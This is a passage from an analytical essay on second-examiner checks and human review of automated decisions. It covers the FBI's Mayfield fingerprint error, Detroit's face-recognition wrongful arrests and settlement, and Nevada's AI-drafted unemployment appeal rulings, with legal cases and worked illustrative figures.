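The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, after reporters began asking about an American suspect. The judge learned from the affidavit that the two laboratories' preliminary findings had differed, but also that the Spanish were believed to be satisfied after the April meeting. The judge therefore had little reason to ask for more. On 19 May Moses confirmed the match. The Spanish police then told the FBI that the print was Daoud's, and the court released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May.

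Unlike the FBI's verifier, the Spanish laboratory had no stake in the match, could put its disagreement in writing, and could not be overruled by the FBI. Its objection still did not keep Mayfield out of jail, and he was lucky that the Spanish found the right man.

### Blind verification at the FBI

The FBI laboratory changed its procedures over the next seven years. Its examiners must now mark and document the features of a crime-scene print before they look at any known print. If they notice something new during the comparison, they must record it on a second photograph, so that a reviewer can tell which features they saw before seeing the known print. These records are close to a statement of reasons, part of which the examiner writes before knowing the answer.

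An ordinary verification is still an open check, but a supervisor now chooses the verifier, who must document a separate examination. For the riskiest cases, the laboratory has added a blinded second check, which it calls blind verification. This applies mainly to cases that depend on a single print, as Mayfield's did. An identification from a single print now needs both an ordinary and a blind verification.

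The laboratory takes three steps to keep the second examiner from guessing the first examiner's conclusion. For blind verification, it sends both identifications and single prints that the first examiner excluded or could not decide on, because an examiner who received only identifications would know that somebody had already declared a match. The blind verifier comes from a different team and so is less likely to have overheard discussions of the case. The verifier also gets plain photographs, because an image of the computer's search screen would reveal that the software had proposed the candidate. Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess the earlier conclusion.

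An internal review team had wanted to go further and mix in decoy prints, including difficult pairs that did not match. Wieners worked with several examiners to make some, but found it slow and laborious. An office that wants to plant errors in benefit decisions should expect similar trouble, though a payslip is surely easier to alter convincingly than a fingerprint.

The Inspector General had also recommended sending disputed verifications to new examiners, because one of the original two might be "talked into" agreeing. The laboratory instead kept a procedure in which the two examiners first discuss their disagreement and exchange notes. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the unit chief and then, if necessary, to a scientific board. An identification that needed this procedure gets a blind verification afterwards, which partly meets the concern. Still, disagreement has become normal,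 since every examiner interviewed for the 2011 review had been involved in at least a few disputes.

The laboratory also said it had issued no report with a known latent fingerprint error since 2004. This is encouraging but not very informative, because the laboratory would not have known about the Mayfield error if Spain had not identified Daoud.

### What a blinded second examiner can and can't catch

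Combining separate judgements generally improves accuracy, as in Corbett and Munneke's airport-scan experiment, but it helps less when both people find the same cases hard. A database search tends to produce such cases. Suppose a search proposes 100 innocent people, and an examiner accepts 90% of the five who are close lookalikes and 6% of the other 95.

| | Close lookalikes accepted, out of 5 | Others accepted, out of 95 | Total |
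|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 4.5 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| Two blinded examiners who must both agree | 4.1 | 0.3 | 4.4 |

The second examiner more than halves the number of false matches, but nearly all of this improvement comes from the easier cases. The second examiner saves fewer than one in ten of the close lookalikes from a false match. If the two examiners' errors were unrelated across all 100 people, only about one false match would remain.

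Blind verification might still have saved Mayfield, because the upper left part of the print was visibly different, even though ten points really were similar. Several people who were not responsible for the match noticed the difference. An examiner who had not heard Green's explanation would have had to invent their own explanation for the difference or reject the match. Someone facing an even closer lookalike would need a different sort of evidence.

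### Detroit's second examiner

Detroit police bought face recognition software in 2017 and, BridgeDetroit reports, used it for nearly two years without a policy. The Detroit Police Department's directive *Facial Recognition* (2019), which took effect on 19 September 2019, required an examiner who found a likely candidate to get at least one other examiner and a supervisor to corroborate the result. All of them had to sign. In their report to the detective, they had to explain how the examiner had reached the conclusion and warn, in capital letters, that the result was not a positive identification.

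A presentation by the Detroit Police Department (2024) describes how a first analyst picks a possible candidate, a second analyst reviews that choice, and a supervisor reviews it if the second analyst agrees. This rule resembles Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, with a supervisor added. The second analyst sees the first analyst's choice and doesn't get a fresh set of faces to choose from.

Two known wrongful arrests resulted from searches made before this rule. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* describes Michael Oliver's arrest. A detective took a distorted still from a video of someone snatching a phone in May 2019, and the software led police to Oliver. They arrested him on his way to work that July and held him for more than two days.

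Robert Williams's case began with a shoplifting in 2018. In March 2019 Jennifer Coulson, an examiner with the Michigan State Police, searched for the thief's face. She explains her method in *Videotaped Deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2023). Two algorithms each returned either 243 photographs or none, and a search of an FBI database returned 50 or none. She would compare the eyes, nose, mouth, ears and other features of each face with those in the crime scene picture. If that picture was very clear, the right person was usually among the first 25, but if it was poor, she typically went through as many as 150.

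So when the picture was worse, she considered more strangers and had less detail for ruling them out. She also wrote reports only on comparisons that produced a lead. A second examiner reading such a report would see why one face fitted, but not how closely some of the rejected faces had fitted.

Coulson objected when a lawyer said that her search had "identified" Williams, because in her view she had supplied an investigative lead. The detective needed to check that lead, but *First Amended Complaint* (2024), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others filed for Williams, alleges that he relied on it almost entirely. According to the complaint, even a basic check would have shown that Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. The police chief called the detective's work "clearly sloppy". Officers arrested Williams at his home in January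 2020 (Wray, 2021, *Detroit sued over facial recognition arrest error*).

By then the new directive was four months old. It limited the software to violent crimes and home invasions, so it would not have allowed a search over shoplifting. But the detective already had the lead from March.

### The arrest of Porcha Woodruff

The requirement for a second examiner had been in force for more than three years when Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 for a carjacking she had not committed. According to the ACLU of Michigan, she was eight months pregnant, and police arrested her in front of her children.

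Police ran video from a petrol station through the software, which led them to a file photograph of Woodruff. Michigan Public (2025) reports that they put her picture in a line-up with those of other women, and the victim chose her. If the department followed its own rules, two examiners and a supervisor had approved the lead before the line-up. They may have been right to approve it, since their task was to judge whether Woodruff was a plausible candidate, and the victim evidently thought she looked like the carjacker.

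| | Brandon Mayfield | Robert Williams | Porcha Woodruff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer search | Fourth of 20 candidates | A candidate from galleries of up to 243 | A police file photograph |
| Second examiner | Agreed, knowing the first result | Not yet required by Detroit | Required by Detroit |
| What seemed to confirm it | Verification, then the court's expert | A line-up | The victim's choice in a line-up |
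| Where the error passed | When examiners compared the prints, and again after the Spanish objection | When the detective treated a lead as nearly enough for an arrest | When police treated the line-up as independent evidence |

Woodruff sued the officer who had prepared the arrest warrant. In August 2025 federal judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the case. Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the level of suspicion US law requires for an arrest. The officer also had not been immediately aware of any evidence that would have cleared Woodruff. Her lawyer said she would appeal.

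If that reasoning stands, an officer in this position has little legal incentive to look for such evidence. The ACLU had argued in *Woodruff v. Oliver*, its account of the case, that the police tainted the investigation by relying on faulty face recognition.

### Why a line-up can't confirm a lookalike

A line-up works as a test because an innocent suspect should look no more like the culprit than the others do. That holds reasonably well when detectives found the suspect through, say, a phone record, but it fails when software picked her because of her face. Even if the software is wrong, she probably resembles the culprit more than anyone else in the line-up does, so an honest witness may well choose her.

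As a made-up example, suppose the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the line-up. Suppose also that a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time, and an innocent lookalike 40% of the time.

| How police found the suspect | Chance of guilt before the line-up | Chance of guilt after the witness picks the suspect |
|---|---|---|
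| Evidence unrelated to appearance | 50% | 92% |
| Face recognition | 50% | 60% |

In the first row, the witness's choice is twelve times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if the suspect is innocent (0.60 ÷ 0.05). In the second, it is only one and a half times as likely (0.60 ÷ 0.40). A detective who misses this difference will think the second identification almost proves the case, when it adds very little evidence of guilt.

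This can happen even if the witness knows nothing about the software and the officer showing the photographs doesn't know which one is the suspect. Keeping the officer unaware prevents hints, but it doesn't change the resemblance in the photograph. Even a blinded second examiner has the same limitation, because both examiners and the witness are judging, in some form, the same resemblance that the software has already assessed. People also tend to confuse some of the same faces as software does, as they did in Kokje and colleagues' experiment.

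Better evidence would have to come from something other than the face. A detective could look for phone data that placed Williams elsewhere, a fingerprint in the stolen car, or DNA. These checks are no more likely to implicate an innocent lookalike than any other innocent person.

### The 2024 settlement

Detroit first responded to the Woodruff case by adding approvers. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023), revised that August, required a detective with a face recognition lead to get written approval from two commanding officers before making an arrest or asking for a warrant.

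The more important changes came in June 2024, when Detroit settled with Williams. The city also paid him $300,000, The Independent reports. It did not admit liability. The terms are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which can enforce them for four years.

The police may no longer arrest someone or ask for a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a line-up. They also need independent and reliable evidence. Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that such evidence, not counting the software's lead, already points to the suspect. This order is right because the witness's choice is then no longer the main reason to believe the software.

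The line-up may not include an image that came from the search. This rule seems less useful on its own, because if the search found a lookalike, a different photograph would still show the wrong person. Only people who saw the suspect in person may act as witnesses, and an officer who doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect presents them one at a time.

The settlement also gives later approvers more to examine. The lead report must include the original picture and any edited version, and identify anything that makes the picture unreliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. It must state how many other photographs of the same person were in the database, and when police took them. If the software matched only an old photograph of someone and none of five better ones, an approver would have good reason to be suspicious. The report must also state that the result will always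 be false if the culprit isn't in the database, as happened with Daoud. Detectives must attach the report to any warrant request.

The accompanying form has room for five names: the examiner, a peer reviewer, their supervisor and the two commanding officers. The commanding officers tick "approved" or "denied" and sign. Above their signatures, the form has boxes for further evidence, such as a DNA match, phone records or witness statements. Nobody has to explain on the form why that evidence points to this suspect or whether it is independent of the face match. A hurried captain could tick "witness statements" for the same line-up that the rules treat as insufficient. De Cooman's version of the check would require the detective to write down those reasons and the captain to approve them.

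Warnings alone have not reliably prevented wrongful arrests. In a letter about police policy, the ACLU of Maryland notes that in most known wrongful arrests based on face recognition, the police had been warned that the result was not enough to identify anyone. Detroit's 2019 report form included such a warning.

The settlement also required the department's Civil Rights Division to audit every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. The division had to tell the prosecutor about any case it found that rested only on a lead, or only on a lead and a line-up. Such an audit is one of the few ways to find errors that no defendant has exposed, though here the department was auditing itself.

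Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that the department used face recognition only nine times in 2025, 91% less than in 2023, and attributes part of the fall to the settlement. Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest a lookalike, but nine cases are far too few to show whether the remaining leads are more accurate. With so few searches, the department could run a blinded check on every one, in which a second examiner would go through the whole gallery without knowing whether the first had picked anyone, or whom.

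## Nevada unemployment appeals: AI drafts the ruling and a referee signs it

People who disagree with a decision on unemployment benefits in Nevada can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony from all sides, and issues a written decision within 30 days. In 2024 the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation arranged for a Google AI tool to draft those decisions.

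Under the plan described in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the tool reads the hearing transcript and the documents, looks up Nevada law and earlier appeals, and recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim, with an analysis to support the recommendation. A referee then signs and issues the decision or, if they disagree, revises it, and the department investigates the discrepancy. A committee checks for bias and invented facts, meeting weekly while the department tunes the system and quarterly after launch.

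The department wanted to issue rulings faster. Referees took three hours on average to review a hearing and write the decision, while the tool could produce a ruling within five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*.

### Conflicting accounts of the launch

In May 2025 the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, described the tool as if referees were already using it. He said the AI took two minutes to produce a decision and the referee took another three to five to check it (Route Fifty, *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025). That September, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's award submission, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reported that turnaround times had fallen by up to 75%.

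But in March 2026 the department was still planning to start "in the coming weeks", according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and had not used all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said his staff had fixed both problems. The earlier accounts may have described a trial as ordinary use. A later opinion column, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, treats the tool as launched but gives no results.

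None of these accounts reports how many drafts referees revised or how many signed rulings turned out to be wrong. The closest figure to an error rate is a target in the contract, which required the tool to reach decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. The department hoped to do a little better. At 90%, referees would receive 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000.

*Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) put the contract's cost at roughly $1.38 million, while the 2026 report gives a total price of $2.6 million, of which the department had spent about $1.1 million.

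### An approver without a drafter

In Nevada, AI replaces the human drafter and writes both the decision and the reasons for it, so the referee may be the only person who considers the case after the hearing. The referee signs the ruling, and a claimant could not tell from reading it that AI wrote the first draft.

The referee has one advantage over the approvers in earlier examples. As Stanfield pointed out, referees took part in the hearing, so they know what to look for. Suppose a hotel cook says she got no warnings before the hotel fired her, and her supervisor says he gave her two. If the draft says the cook admitted receiving two warnings, a referee who questioned her that morning may notice the mistake at once. After three weeks and dozens of other hearings, it would be much easier to miss, especially in a fluent text. Experiments with AI-written explanations give little cause to expect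 that the referee would catch it by reading the draft's reasons.

The March 2026 report says two state workers will be involved in each case but doesn't explain what the second one does. Nevada has something close to a four-eyes check if that person reads the evidence and can reject the ruling, but not if they only send transcripts to the tool.

The rule on discrepancies could help the department learn where the tool fails. But it also makes revising a draft more trouble than signing it, because signing doesn't trigger an investigation even when the draft is wrong. Bryan Driscoll, the human resources consultant who wrote the opinion column, expects a referee who keeps rejecting drafts to become known for slowing down cases.

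### How much of a hearing fits into five minutes?

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute and read at roughly 250. On those assumptions, an hour of testimony takes 36 minutes to read, and a five-hour hearing, the longest Stanfield mentioned, takes three hours. If the draft ruling has 750 words, reading it takes three minutes. The rest of the review is available for evidence:

| Length of review | Time left after reading the draft | Testimony the referee can reread |
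|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | None | None |
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 7 minutes | About 12 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 27 minutes | 45 minutes |

A referee who reviews a draft in five minutes therefore relies almost entirely on memory. There is no time to read payslips, emails or other exhibits, and a referee can't remember a document that nobody discussed at the hearing. If each finding in the draft linked to the matching line of the transcript, the referee could check the cook's supposed admission in seconds, but the links would not reveal a document that the tool had left out.

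By 2026 the department was giving a more realistic estimate of 10 to 30 minutes for human review, on top of the tool's five minutes. It also said that deciding an appeal without AI takes from ten minutes to several hours. The tool may therefore save no time on the simplest appeals, but it could save the referee about two and a half hours on a three-hour case. The 75% reduction in the award submission is roughly consistent with this, since it would cut a three-hour case to 45 minutes.

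Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised time savings are possible only "if the review is very cursory". This is true of the five-minute figure, but a referee could spend half an hour on a long case and still keep most of the savings.

### Why a court may not correct the facts

The benefits claimant whose refusal letter misstated her income could appeal with her February payslip, but the wrong statement about the cook is in the appeal ruling itself. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact. A court might therefore have to accept the ruling's statement that the cook admitted receiving two warnings.

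The concern is greatest for findings that depend on whom the referee believed. A judge can catch a misquoted statute by looking it up, but a judge who did not hear the witnesses has little basis for rejecting a finding that the supervisor was the more credible one. Courts defer to such findings largely because the person who made them heard the witnesses. That justification is weak when software has inferred credibility from a transcript and the referee has spent five minutes on the result.

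The cook might still get the ruling overturned if the transcript plainly contradicts it and her lawyer finds the passage. But many claimants have no lawyer, and the state does not need their consent to use the tool. A claimant who doesn't know that AI wrote the ruling has less reason to suspect that it contains an invented admission.

### What must a signatory do personally?

Australian courts have examined this question closely in cases about ministers who sign documents their departments prepared. The European concept of meaningful human intervention raises a similar question, but the Australian judgments give more detail about what the minister read and for how long.

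*Tickner v Chapman* (1995) concerned a minister who had to consider objections and other submissions before protecting an Aboriginal site from a bridge development. He relied on a summary, and the court found that he had not done his duty. Chief Justice Black described considering a document as "an active intellectual process" directed at it. Justice Burchett accepted that staff could help the minister find out what the documents contained, but the minister then had to evaluate them himself.

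In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia applied this standard to a hurried decision. At 4:15 one afternoon, the court had set aside the immigration minister's cancellation of two men's visas and ordered their release. Officials prepared about 700 pages of new papers, including draft reasons for cancelling both visas again. The minister signed the drafts unaltered at 8:18 and 8:25 that evening.

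The judges worked out from emails and phone records that the minister had at most 43 minutes for both cases. To read everything in that time, he would have had to read 16 pages a minute. In the signed reasons, he stated that he had given "full consideration" to all the information, but the judges did not accept that he could have done so in the time. Neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence to the contrary. The court set the decisions aside again.

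There is no fixed minimum time. In 2020 the Federal Court of Australia rejected a similar challenge in *Chetcuti*, where the minister had spent about an hour on one decision. A signatory also doesn't always have to read the original documents. In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), the High Court of Australia upheld the decision of a minister who had read a 13-page departmental submission and 15 pages of draft reasons, but none of the 213 pages of letters and other material supporting an American who wanted his visa back. The court also confirmed that a minister may adopt draft reasons if they are the minister's actual reasons for the decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making* explains that departmental summaries must be accurate and include all the material facts.

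These judgments don't bind Nevada, and a referee who has spent hours at a hearing has done far more than any of these ministers did. But the judgments suggest two tests for an AI-drafted ruling. The first is whether the draft describes the evidence completely and accurately, which it won't if the tool overlooked documents. The second is whether it gives the referee's own reasons. If the referee disbelieved the cook because her dates kept changing, but the draft says it was because she admitted receiving warnings, the referee shouldn't sign it, even if the result is correct.

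*McQueen* also depends on the High Court's view that a department's collective knowledge is the minister's own, because ministers can't do everything alone. That view may not extend to software. A judge would have to decide whether a Google model's output counts as part of the department's knowledge.

### Pasquale's argument for a human who gives reasons

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the Cornell law professor Frank Pasquale uses the Nevada plan to argue that people affected by official decisions are often entitled to reasons that a human has worked out in response to their arguments. He makes exceptions for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as an online fishing licence, as long as people can appeal to a human. Unemployment appeals are different because they involve judgement calls and ambiguous terms, and may leave someone without an income.

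An obvious reply is that judges have long signed opinions drafted by their clerks. Pasquale answers that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has experienced, whereas generative AI "is merely a next-token predictor". This is his weaker answer, because a description of how models produce text doesn't settle whether their rulings are right. Current models often apply rules to facts well, and a referee with direct experience of the world can still misread a transcript.

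His other answer does not depend on how capable the AI is. Under *Tickner*, the person with the legal power has to engage with the arguments, whoever or whatever prepared the summary, so even a perfect draft would not satisfy that duty. But Pasquale doesn't discuss *McQueen*, which lets signatories rely more on prepared material than his quotations from *Tickner* suggest.

US law gives Pasquale less support. Agencies must "articulate a satisfactory explanation" for their actions, and he thinks the word "articulate" implies thought. A court could just as easily read it as requiring a good explanation, whoever wrote it. He also notes that the US has no equivalent of the British and Australian rule against officials surrendering their discretion, which might apply to overreliance on AI. Driscoll points instead to the test the US Supreme Court set for benefit cases in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Courts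 weigh what the person stands to lose and the risk of a wrongful refusal against the government's interest in efficiency, so the cost of a more careful review matters as well as its benefit.

### When a rubber stamp may be reasonable

Adam Samaha, another American law professor, thinks the case against rubber-stamping in government is "surprisingly limited". In the abstract of his 2025 article *Rubber Stamps*, reproduced in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, he argues that it can produce decent decisions at a tolerable cost or help officials cope with too much work. When the law gives one official authority over far more decisions than anyone could examine, that official can examine a few properly and trust the people who prepared the rest.

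Daniel Walters, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, notes that rubber stamps are often worse than the alternatives, because an agency pays for an extra step that adds little when it could save money by openly giving the decision to whoever does the work. In Nevada that would mean letting the AI decide, which the department has ruled out.

Delay also harms claimants. The department had more than 40,000 appeals waiting in 2023. The longer claimants waited, the more likely they were to fall behind on payments for their homes, cars and credit cards. A claimant entitled to benefits may be worse off waiting six months for a careful ruling than getting a hasty one next week, as long as the hasty one is probably right.

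Overload is a weaker excuse for not reading the evidence now than it was in 2023. Sewell told Gizmodo in 2024 that the backlog had fallen below 5,000, though The Nevada Independent had reported more than 10,000 that summer. By either count, most of the backlog was gone before the tool was ready, and by March 2026 it had subsided. Referees now have time to read the evidence in at least the difficult cases.

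Samaha is sceptical about most remedies for rubber-stamping. Personal sign-offs and waiting periods take few resources but have limited effects, so Nevada's main safeguard, the referee's signature, is one of the weaker remedies. He expects more from live explanations and from "thoughtfulness audits", which check whether an official really considered a case, but these take the most resources. In a passage that Pasquale quotes, he doubts such audits because rubber-stamping is hard to define and prove, even random audits take resources, and the people who want audits often lack the power to order them. He also warns that rubber-stamping is easier to hide when machines can easily write reasons.

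An agency can avoid the problem of definition by auditing results. For instance, a second referee could decide a sample of appeals again, and nobody would have to prove what the first referee was thinking. The other two objections remain, because the audit would still take staff time and the department would have to choose to examine itself.

### What a second reviewer would cost

After a federal court in Mississippi issued an error-ridden order, Judge Henry Wingate began requiring a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, according to the blog dwlangham (2025), which cites the Magnolia Tribune. Nevada could also require an independent second review of draft rulings, either in every appeal or only in some.

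The following comparison covers 1,000 appeals. It assumes that 100 AI drafts are wrong, the most the contract allows, and that the referee catches 40 of them in reviews that average 20 minutes, leaving 60 wrong rulings. Half of all rulings, and half of the wrong ones, are refusals. A second reviewer also takes 20 minutes per ruling and catches 40% of the errors in the rulings reviewed. Deciding a case again from the record takes three hours and catches 80% of errors. The comparison also assumes that nobody introduces new mistakes. Apart from the contract's target and the department's times, these figures are made up.

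| Second human review | Extra staff hours | Wrong rulings corrected, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Every ruling | 333 | 24 |
| Refusals only | 167 | 12 |
| Random 5% of rulings | 17 | About 1 |
| Random 5%, decided again from the record | 150 | 2 or 3 |

The department could have a second person review every AI-drafted ruling and still save more than three quarters of the time the old system took. At three hours each, 1,000 decisions written without AI take 3,000 hours. If a referee and a second reviewer each spend 20 minutes per decision, the same number takes 667 hours. The saving disappears only if referees working without AI average 40 minutes or less per decision, which is possible if most appeals are simple.

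The benefit is less certain than the time required. The second reviewer would not have attended the hearing and in 20 minutes could read only the draft and less than half an hour of testimony. If that person caught only 10% of the remaining errors, the department would correct six rulings in the same 333 hours, or one every 56 hours. It might then be better to give the referee the extra time for their own review.

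Checking only refusals costs half as much as checking every ruling, and it corrects the errors most likely to leave someone without rent money. But it also gives a tired referee a reason to grant doubtful claims, because no colleague checks grants. The department would need to track whether the share of grants rose after the rule began.

A random sample could supply the error rate, which is missing from every public account of the tool. A 5% sample of 10,000 appeals would include 500. If the second decisions exposed errors in 6% of those, the department could be fairly confident that the rate of such errors across all 10,000 was between 4% and 8%. It should publish the result alongside the share of drafts that referees revise, because that share is hard to interpret on its own.

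Nevada could also have the referee, who was at the hearing, spend five minutes recording the main findings of fact and which witnesses were credible before opening the draft. That would take 83 hours per 1,000 appeals, a quarter of the time needed for a second reviewer to check every case. The cook's denial would then be on record in the referee's own words, and software could flag that it contradicts the admission the AI attributed to her. This would partly supply the human reasons Pasquale wants.
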